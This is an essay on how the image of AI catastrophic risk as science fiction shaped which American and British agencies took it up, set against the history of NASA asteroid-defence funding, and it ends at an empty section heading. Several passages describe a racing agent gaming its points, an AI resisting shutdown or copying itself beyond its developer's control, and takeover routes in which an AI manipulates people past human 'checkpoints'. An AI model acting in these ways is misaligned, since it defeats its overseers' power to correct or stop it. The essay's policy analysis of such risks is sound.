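# How the perception of AI risk as science fiction has shaped which government agencies deal with it

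## How a risk becomes an agency's job

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, through misuse or systems that act outside human control. It includes extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out. Researchers were warning about both long before 2023, but many officials and members of the public regarded the warnings as science fiction. Most government bodies had no reason, mandate or money to work on these risks. By December 2026, several parts of the American and British governments had taken up the subject, and intelligence and defence officials had taken the lead in Washington.

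Responses to warnings about AI risk have varied more than the warnings themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng reputedly joked in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, treats the danger as a topic for patient research while officials spend most of their time on more urgent harms. The Biden administration had already put the testing of advanced AI models in the Commerce Department, among scientists who write measurement standards for industry, which made the subject look like a matter of product safety. Then in October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the head of the intelligence agencies, to lead a federal task force on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director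 Jay Clayton* (2026). Whether the warnings are treated as a research topic, a product-safety matter or a national security threat depends partly on AI itself and partly on how governments divide up work.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Some of the confusion arises because "AI risk" covers several different worries. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI policy whether they mean accidents, misuse by an adversary, or loss of control over autonomous systems.

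In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the AI system helps, as when a criminal group has a model search a hospital's software for security flaws. In an accident, nobody wants the harm, as when the system makes something up or writes faulty code that an engineer installs in a power station. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes ordinary malfunctions that an operator can end by shutting the system down.

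Loss of control is the risk that people call futuristic, along with the extinction scenarios that build on it. The evidence partly explains why. The experts could cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups that were already using AI for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, they could cite developers who added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. For loss of control, they had laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas.

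Officials have written this difference into an agency's remit. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told its small AI testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. All three are mainly forms of misuse. Loss of control is not listed, though "such as" does not rule it out.

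The line between demonstrable and futuristic risks may not be in the right place. The Brookings commentary, which is sceptical that existential risk is urgent, describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, assuming that collecting points would mean winning. The agent went round in circles picking up points and never finished the race. That accident was harmless, but if a far more capable system had a badly specified goal, staying switched on would be useful to it, because it could not reach the goal after being shut down. On this argument, loss of control is the same fault in a stronger machine. The commentary replied that there was plenty of time, because AI agents in mid-2025 were nowhere near matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research, but that premise was soon out of date. Officials face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an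 "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

### Mandate, money, staff and a committee

An official cannot spend public money on a danger just because she believes in it. Her agency needs a legal mandate, either a statute or an executive order, that makes the danger its responsibility. It also needs a budget line, staff who can tell a weak warning from a strong one, and a legislative committee that oversees the work, asks hard questions about it, and may defend it when other legislators want cuts.

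A risk that no agency is responsible for gets none of these, and the reason is circular. Without an office, no one files a budget request. Without money, no one hires the people who would collect evidence, and without evidence a committee chair has little reason to call the hearing that might create the office. The risk also has to compete with other problems. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that attention and resources are limited, so only some problems reach a government's agenda. AI risks are also hard to assign because they cut across sectors, while many institutions are organised by sector, as the Federation of American Scientists briefing describes. A bank regulator, a health regulator and an army can each reasonably assume that a general-purpose AI model is somebody else's job.

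An agency can also have only some of what it needs. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but lacking money, authority and influence. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to it.

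### Policy image and venue

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones give an account of how institutions gain and lose responsibility for problems. A policy image, in their terms, is how people in politics commonly describe an issue and feel about it. A venue is the agency, committee or court with authority over the issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes policy images as a mix of information and emotional appeal that are hard to separate.

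A president or a full Congress can focus on only one or a few big issues at a time. Everything else goes to small groups of specialists (agency officials, committee members and interested companies) who work in parallel and mostly out of public view. When one such group has a subject to itself, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. It depends on having an institution in charge of the subject and an image of the subject that makes this control seem natural. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on their theory, Cairney (2011) explains that insiders keep others out by presenting the problem as largely solved, or as too dull or technical for outsiders.

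People who lose inside a monopoly can try to change minds there. If that fails, they can go "venue shopping", which means looking for another body that is receptive to a different image of the problem. This often works, because few problems naturally belong to one body. Congress treated tobacco as a farming matter for much of the twentieth century. When campaigners got people to see it as a health problem instead, health committees took it up and eventually held more hearings on it than the agriculture committees did.

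Events can then move quickly. A new image gives officials who had stayed away a reason to think the issue is theirs. These newcomers mostly want change, and they spread the new image further, which brings in more venues. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback. The agencies and rules created during this period remain after public attention fades.

Budgets show the same pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of American federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003. Most changes were tiny, few were moderate, and a surprising number were enormous. If governments adjusted smoothly to the world, the changes would form a bell curve. Cairney reports that the roughly 3,300 yearly changes included 75 increases of more than 160 per cent, whereas a bell curve would have produced 15 to 20 outliers.

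### How nuclear power changed hands

In the autumn of 1945 Congress had to decide who would handle atomic energy, as *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a Congressional Research Service study, recounts (Davis 2004). The War Department drafted a bill, which the House promptly sent to its Committee on Military Affairs. Senators fought over where to send it, because several feared that choosing the military committee would signal that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument". The Senate set up a special committee instead. Its chairman, a freshman senator named Brien McMahon, wrote a rival bill for civilian control, and President Truman privately dropped his support for the War Department's version. Congress eventually created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with exclusive jurisdiction over the whole subject, including military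 uses.

For more than twenty years, the joint committee and the commission held about as complete a monopoly as American government has produced. The joint committee saw secret data closed to other committees, and the law obliged the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". People associated nuclear power with progress. According to Baumgartner and Jones's book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Public enthusiasm set the direction of policy, and experts handled the details. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

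In the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to use public hearings on reactor licences to warn about the dangers of nuclear power, and in the 1970s negative press articles started to outnumber positive ones. Other parts of government then became involved. Courts applied a new environmental law to licences the Atomic Energy Commission had already granted, and state and local governments used planning rules to delay plants. In 1974 the House gave a different committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy, and President Ford signed a law that abolished the commission and put a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission in charge of safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

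The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in 1979, after all of this. It fixed the public's image of nuclear power as dangerous, but the bodies that had been in charge of nuclear power had already lost control of it. Accounts that credit a single dramatic incident with moving an issue from one agency to another can easily get the order wrong.

The theory describes such shifts better than it isolates their cause. Davis attributes much of the joint committee's power to its members' personalities and to circumstance. Image, attention and money also tend to change together. Federal spending on crime doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings had all risen together. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that nobody can say which was the main cause, and crime itself was rising too.

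AI catastrophic risk also started from a different position than nuclear power, whose critics had to break an existing policy monopoly. For years, people worried about AI catastrophe had no venue to fight over. Asteroid defence is a closer comparison in this respect. Its advocates had to overcome the "giggle factor", the embarrassment that makes officials laugh at a risk instead of assessing it.

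### One hazard, four descriptions

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can find unknown flaws in software, write programs to exploit them, and work for days without supervision. The agent stays the same in everything that follows.

If AI is called a weapon, the worry is that a hostile army or spy service will steal it or build its equal. That threat falls to the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the American intelligence agencies and advises the president, would want to know what rivals have. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, as it did in 2026 with Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI developer Anthropic.

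A cyber official sees the same agent as a threat to hospitals, pipelines and town halls whose software has security flaws. The obvious agency to handle it is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps the operators of such systems find and fix those flaws.

A buyer could make a consumer complaint if a company promised a safe product and its AI agent then wrecked the buyer's files or broke into a neighbour's. The Federal Trade Commission can act in such a case because it can take companies to court for deceiving their customers. But it does not test AI models before they go on sale, and neither does anyone else with the standing of the road-safety officials who crash-test cars, publish the results and prescribe standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) makes this comparison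 with road safety.

It is hard to say which office would be responsible for an AI agent that might copy itself to machines its developer does not control and resist attempts to stop it, or for a much more capable successor that could do the same and eventually kill everyone. The closest is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which can examine a model with the developer's agreement but has no power to give orders. The Federation of American Scientists briefing proposes that the centre lead or own many of the tasks in governing the most capable systems, such as incident reporting and access controls.

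An advocate who wants somebody in government to act this year therefore has good reason to talk about weapons, hackers or customers, even if extinction worries her most. The agencies that respond will then address only part of the risk. Officials at CISA, for example, will help the hospital patch its software, but it isn't their job to find out whether anyone could shut the agent down.

The testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an order by President Trump that executive agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay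 Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The capitalised phrase therefore means AI in general, not AI beyond human ability. CAISI said in a May 2026 release that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, all under voluntary agreements with developers.

Its British counterpart, UK AISI, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Like the American centre, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it has several times the funding and, according to Transformer, more influence across government. It works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

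## How asteroid defence went from a joke to a budget line

*Planetary Defense* (2000), a paper by the US Air Force officer Martin France, refers repeatedly to a "giggle factor". France wrote that people raised their eyebrows whenever anyone proposed defending the Earth against asteroids, whether at cocktail parties or at congressional budget hearings. Even committed supporters joked about it with colleagues, which they would never have done about an epidemic or a genocide. Yet France cited an estimate that an American had a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact, about the same as in an aircraft accident. The figure is that high because a single large impact, however rare, could kill hundreds of millions of people.

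Ridicule affected budgets by making agencies reluctant to take on asteroid defence. Several would gladly have accepted money or credit for a working system, France thought, but each risked embarrassment over a programme that might not work and might never be used in anyone's lifetime. Nobody knew whom a future impact would kill, so the potential victims could not lobby for a defence. The Air Force had most of the equipment suited to the search, but its Space Command ranked asteroid detection between 53rd and 62nd on its lists of 65 shortcomings to fix. The Federal Emergency Management Agency left impacts out of its ten-year plan.

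Air Force leaders were reluctant to take on asteroid defence partly because they feared embarrassment, but also because they feared having to divert scarce money to a job that many of them considered remote from fighting wars. Either fear could lead an official to turn down a programme, so it is hard to tell from a refusal alone which one was behind it.

### Sixteen years of near misses and plans

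On 23 March 1989 an asteroid about half a kilometre wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007), a background paper for a hearing on the subject. Congress responded in 1990 by telling NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on intercepting them.

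The workshop on finding asteroids reported in January 1992. It proposed six new telescopes to look for objects more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact could cause a global catastrophe. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. The plan took its name, Spaceguard, from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. NASA bought none of the telescopes and provided much less than $1 million for the work, France reports. The workshop's chairman, the NASA scientist David Morrison, later told Congress that there had been very little support at the time outside the House science committee (Morrison's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, 2002).

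In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and people watched the explosions on television and the internet. Within weeks the House committee asked NASA to catalogue the kilometre-sized objects near Earth within ten years. A new expert group produced a cheaper plan, costing about $60 million over fifteen years. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast, credits the comet with much of the impetus for the agency's search programme, which NASA did not set up until 1998.

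By then some politicians were mocking those who neglected the asteroid search. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican chairman of the House space subcommittee, held a hearing in May 1998, between the releases of two films about impacts from space, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. He was annoyed that NASA had not funded the search as recommended, but had moved $50 million to a satellite that Vice President Al Gore wanted, which would send internet users a constant picture of the Earth. He said it might be useful for watching "from a distance as the Earth is being pulverized by asteroids". France thought the hearing was partly partisan. The two science fiction films were also part of the reason it was held.

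The programme that followed received about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). Astronomers refurbished old telescopes because they could not afford new ones, and a detector developed with Air Force money soon did about half of the world's scanning. By the end of 2010, two years late, they had found 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects, so most of the search for asteroids that could end civilisation was complete before the budget rose sharply.

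### The 2005 mandate

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding, by 2020, 90 per cent of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to destroy a city. The law also made warning of such objects one of NASA's basic statutory purposes. Agencies rarely get a mandate this clear, but it came with no money, as Casey Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. Dreier is head of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and asteroid defence.

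The summary of NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) acknowledges that Congress had asked NASA to recommend a way of doing the search and propose a budget for it. NASA's reply listed options but recommended none and proposed no budget. NASA told Congress that it could not start a new programme because of budget constraints. It planned to keep spending $4.1 million a year until 2012, whereas one proposed telescope would have needed about $125 million over twelve years to do the survey. For five years after the law passed, NASA spent less on looking for asteroids than on travel for its headquarters staff.

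The search had a mandate and a committee that cared about it, but almost no money or staff. The mandate alone changed very little at first, but it became useful once legislators could point to a missed deadline.

### What each increase followed

The figures below are for American fiscal years, which start the previous October. Those up to 2019 come from Dreier. The approximate 2022 figure comes from Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, and the 2023 figure comes from a second audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The last figure is from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

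| Fiscal year | Asteroid defence, $ million | What lay behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | The 2005 mandate, without funding |
| 2009 | 3.7 | No change |
| 2010 | 5.8 | Small addition |
| 2011 | 7.8 | White House requests 20.8 as it plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Congress funds the higher level |
| 2013 | 20.5 | No change |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA proposes to move an asteroid into orbit round the Moon |
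| 2015 | 40 | No change |
| 2016 | 50 | First 6.4 for a deflection test; coordination office opens |
| 2017 | 60 | Deflection test: 16.1 |
| 2018 | 76 | Deflection test: 41 |
| 2019 | 157 | Deflection test: 98 |
| 2022 | about 150 | Deflection test reaches its target in September |
| 2023 | 135.5 | Space telescope: 90 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | Space telescope: 255.7 |

From 2009 to 2019 the budget grew more than fortyfold, the rise of over 4,000 per cent in Dreier's title. (The 2014 audit gives $20 million for 2011, close to what the White House requested, so the first big jump may have come a year earlier than Dreier's table shows.)

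More than four-fifths of the budget increase between 2016 and 2019 paid for one spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which NASA crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 to change its orbit. Since 2019 the money has gone mainly to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for the 140-metre objects. Excluding the telescope, the 2024 budget was $41 million, almost exactly what the whole programme received in 2014.

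### Why the money came

On 15 February 2013 an object 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than a thousand people. The asteroid defence budget doubled the following year, but the White House had settled its request for that increase before the explosion, according to Dreier. Congress voted the money afterwards, so alarm at the explosion may have helped, though Congress had also funded the 2012 request in full without such an event.

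Events seem to have changed institutions more than budgets. The 1989 near miss led to workshops, and the comet led to a request for a catalogue and eventually a programme. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) connects the office with Chelyabinsk and growing concern about impacts. The 2025 audit gives a more immediate cause, which is that officials justified the office by citing a 2014 recommendation from the inspector general. He had found that a single executive with no staff of his own was overseeing 64 grants and contracts, and had recommended a formal programme. Both accounts could be right, since the 2014 audit describes Chelyabinsk on its first page.

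Being able to measure the hazard also helped scientists make a serious case, although official estimates were still rough. NASA's table in the 2014 audit puts the impact of an object of at least 140 metres at about once in 5,000 years. *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that the president's science adviser told Congress the odds were 1 in 30,000 in any given year. Morrison argued in 2002 that policymakers did not need precise odds, because astronomers can find out decades ahead with a telescope whether a large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth. This made it possible to set a target and count progress towards it. But the scientific case cannot explain the timing of the funding, because it was much the same in 2005, when no money came, as in 2010, when it did.

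NASA was often reluctant to take on this work, and it declined to start the programme that Congress ordered in 2005. For 2023 it needed about $170 million for its NEO Surveyor telescope but asked for only $40 million, and Congress gave it $90 million. The 2005 law finally had some force when Republicans on the House science committee cited it in a complaint to NASA's administrator, and when a 2022 act required the agency to give the telescope priority and report every year until it met the 90 per cent goal. The earlier delays raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and pushed its launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028.

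Dreier thinks asteroid searches won funding because they became useful to people who wanted other things. In 2009 a White House review called the programme to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one alternative destination. The next budget request included five times as much money for finding asteroids, partly because some might be "destinations and resources" for exploration. When NASA asked to double the search budget for 2014, it said the search would support a mission to fetch a small asteroid for astronauts to visit. Congress began funding DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART was about to run out of planetary missions to build.

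This explanation fits the dates better than the others, although the evidence is mostly timing and the wording of budget documents, which agencies write to persuade. A National Research Council report in early 2010 had also separately made the scientific case for more money. The budget did not fall back to $4 million, even though no astronaut has visited an asteroid. In 2018 NASA moved the work out of a general research account and gave it its own major budget line, Planetary Defense, alongside the one for Mars exploration.

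It is less clear how much the decline of ridicule contributed, because nobody seems to have measured what officials thought of asteroid defence from year to year. By 2023 the public took it seriously. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 60 per cent of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. Yet asteroid defence still seemed to rank low within NASA. In May 2025 the coordination office had only one full-time civil servant. The 2025 audit found that planetary scientists tended to value exploration above practical work such as finding hazards. It also found that a NASA policy office had drafted a critical study of the arrangement in 2023 but never released it because the office expected resistance from managers.

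By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger, and in October 2026 it was still building the NEO Surveyor telescope to search for more (NASA, 2026). Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The White House kept it in a 2027 request that would cut NASA's science budget by 46 per cent (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). But in 2025 NASA projected that its asteroid defence budget would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, with the telescope finished and no new mission planned.

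### What carries over to AI

The 2005 law suggests that a statute on AI catastrophic risk may not be enough. An agency can accept a duty, report that it has no money for it, and carry on as before. A numerical target and a deadline at least let a later Congress see that the agency has failed. Such a target would be harder to write for AI, because nobody can say what would count as 90 per cent of the danger.

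Causes that win funding by serving other groups' goals also give those groups influence over priorities. France argued in 2000 that finding and studying asteroids should come well before building anything to deflect them. NASA flew its deflection test years before its search telescope, partly because the test suited a laboratory and its supporters in Congress. Advocates who attach AI catastrophic risk to cybersecurity or competition with China may get money sooner, but their partners will have a say in how it is spent.

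Scientists can use craters on the Earth and the Moon to estimate how often large objects hit them, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its path for decades, whereas AI test results can soon be out of date because developers release new models every few months.

Searching for asteroids restricts nobody, because no industry makes them. It costs public money, and aerospace contractors gain from it. Rules on advanced AI would restrict companies that have a great deal of money at stake and hold much of the evidence about their own systems. The Commerce Department's testing centre needs developers' permission to test their systems, whereas astronomers can track an asteroid without asking anyone.

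NASA had the scientists and spacecraft for asteroid defence, while no agency is such a natural home for AI catastrophic risk. But NASA's claim looked weaker at the time than it does now. Martin France wanted to give the whole mission to the military's Space Command, with NASA's money. Other specialists feared that a military lead would discourage foreign scientists and provide cover for missile defence. Many in the Clinton administration had already suspected that Clementine II, an Air Force mission to an asteroid, was cover for missile defence, and the president vetoed its funding in 1997. Asteroid defence stayed with a civilian agency, while the American government has since put an intelligence chief in charge of its AI task force.

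## Before 2023: why warnings about AI sounded like science fiction

Early reactions to warnings about AI are as hard to interpret as the Air Force's reluctance to take on asteroid defence. Some people who called AI catastrophe science fiction had reasons to think the danger wasn't real or wasn't worth anybody's time. Others would have doubted it whatever the evidence, for instance because they grew up watching robot films. Many probably had both kinds of doubt. The difference matters to anyone trying to change an official's mind, because new evidence can answer the first kind but may not affect the second.

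### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars contained a serious argument. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives at length his answer to a journalist who asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings. Ng said that people might colonise Mars in hundreds of years, and that overpopulation and pollution might then kill many of them. Someone could ask how he could fail to care about those deaths, he said, but he could do nothing useful about them now. He said that AI that turns on people might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work productively on anything so distant.

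Ng based his view that human-level AI was far off partly on machine translation. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he added that almost all the value of the AI of the day came from programs that learn from examples people have labelled, which are in short supply. He thought that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when they should have been thinking about lost jobs. According to Fortune (2016), he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that he did not object to committees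 on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

These were good grounds for thinking the AI of 2015 was harmless, but weaker grounds for predicting when that would change. When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, Ng talked about algorithms and never quite answered. On Quora he wrote that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come, which is hard to reconcile with much confidence that it was centuries away. People who are good at building a technology are not always good at forecasting it. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction might make nuclear weapons possible.

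Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject most of the sceptical arguments they survey in *AI Risk Skepticism*, and they quote a reply that changes the Mars analogy. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities already spend heavily on making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

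Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that safety work may take longer than building the dangerous system. Suppose reliable safeguards would take fifteen years to develop. If dangerous AI is certainly two hundred years away, researchers can wait 185 years before starting. But if it could be anywhere from ten to two hundred years away, they may already be late, and waiting for proof would make them late in exactly the cases that matter. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for proof to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. The argument works well for cheap preparation, such as training researchers or measuring what models can do. It helps much less in deciding how large the effort should be, because people could make the same argument about almost any disaster they can imagine.

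Ng's other point was that early work may be useless even if the danger is real. The computer scientist Michael Littman put this better in a 2015 interview, when he compared designing safeguards for an AI that nobody yet understood to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published a great deal. But Littman could have accepted those papers and still asked whether they would apply to the machines that companies eventually built.

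### No agreed route to disaster

People who warned of extinction disagreed about how it would happen, and some critics doubted that it could happen at all without a great deal of human help. The fullest version of this objection came after many leading AI researchers signed a statement about extinction risk in May 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that someone will build superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any mental task, and then ask how it would kill everyone.

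Richards and colleagues write that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by taking its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligent system would presumably know that it needed people. It would need them until mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation all ran unattended, and robotics advances much more slowly than software. It could hunt people only if it got control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call such steps "checkpoints" because people would notice each one and could intervene.

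Doubters are right that every added detail makes a particular story of AI takeover less likely, but advocates can fairly answer that their case does not depend on any one story. Most people misjudge the probabilities in both arguments. If a catastrophe requires seven independent things to go wrong, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all seven happen is about 48 per cent, which is lower than most people guess. If there are instead seven independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 52 per cent, which is higher than most people guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to make a career of warning about AI, describes both mistakes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008).

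The checkpoints also depend on people's judgement. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might persuade people to build its power stations or deploy weapons for it. They propose teaching the public about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies now train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This is a weak defence against a system they have assumed to be better than people at nearly everything, though it may be sensible against present-day scams.

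### When an "if" turns into a fact

The complaint about speculation is older than the public argument over AI. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) mainly criticised people who wrote about the ethics of immortality, mind-reading implants and other marvels they expected from nanotechnology. They began with an "if", a development that might one day be possible, and moved to a "then" that demanded attention now, as though the development were no longer hypothetical. For instance, if doctors could abolish ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann thought that some enthusiasts had already turned this hypothetical question into an accusation against anyone who doubted the research.

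Trend lines helped make speculative technologies look like the next step from existing ones. The draft minutes of one workshop recorded that paralysed patients could spell out words through a link between brain and computer at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that choosing letters by concentrating hard is not an early stage of transmitting a thought, so the faster spelling was not progress towards machines that read thoughts.

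Nordmann mentioned AI only briefly. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison was partly unfair, since Bostrom had asked readers to consider a possibility and had not called it as likely as not. But the passage Nordmann quoted contains no evidence for the fifty years, and he was right that people who want public attention for a danger should give the public some evidence of it.

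He said he would be satisfied by a case like the one for climate change, where people first convinced themselves that the warming trend was real, without assuming any unknown breakthroughs, and then argued about what to do. More generally, he thought an extrapolation was reasonable if somebody was already paying for research based on it. Human-level AI arguably met that condition by the time of Ng's interview, because Google had bought DeepMind, a company set up to build general AI. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had insisted on an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

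Nordmann's most practical objection was that ethical concern is scarce. This applies with more force to governments, which can pass only so many laws a year. (Whether talk of extinction actually draws concern away from present harms is a question for experiments.)

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided every speculative scenario, scientists would have to proceed without guidance, and some of the most important ethical work would never get done. She argued that ethicists should instead consider how much good the work might do. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) cited her among those who want early reflection and answered that such reflection takes attention away from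 other issues. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, most of them overlooked electrical brain stimulation, which doctors were already using on patients with Parkinson's disease and which can alter moods and even personalities.

Roache seems right that uncertainty does not make a subject unimportant, and Nordmann and Rip partly concede this by arguing about costs. But to apply her standard to AI, an official needed to know roughly how likely a catastrophe was and how much a dollar spent early would reduce the danger, and nobody could say. Without those estimates, very large stakes can determine the result. Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument reaches the same conclusion however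 weak the evidence is.

The comparison works against someone who relies on tiny odds and infinite stakes, but not against someone who thinks the odds are several per cent. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of 80 specialists was a 6 per cent chance of human extinction this century from any cause. Nobody can check that figure against a record, though, and forecasts about AI had earned their poor reputation. Yudkowsky, for example, had once given a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By 2008 he called this "complete gibberish".

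Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as another improbable danger that society is right to give low priority. The example fits their argument poorly, because society did pay for a search, which found most of the largest asteroids at fairly low cost. A danger can rank well below health care and still deserve enough money to find out how big it is. Richards and colleagues accept something close to this, since they support some research on extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority.

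Nordmann and Rip had themselves complained that nobody had much incentive to carry out "reality checks" on predictions about technology, and that no institution existed to do so. Their complaint supports having an office to test such predictions, but neither the American nor the British government had one for advanced AI until 2023. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald took a middle position. He accepted speculation if writers made clear what kind of knowledge about the future they were claiming, but he classed it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. An official who agreed with him might have funded a seminar on AI risk, but probably not a programme to deal with it.

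### Why a true warning can still sound false

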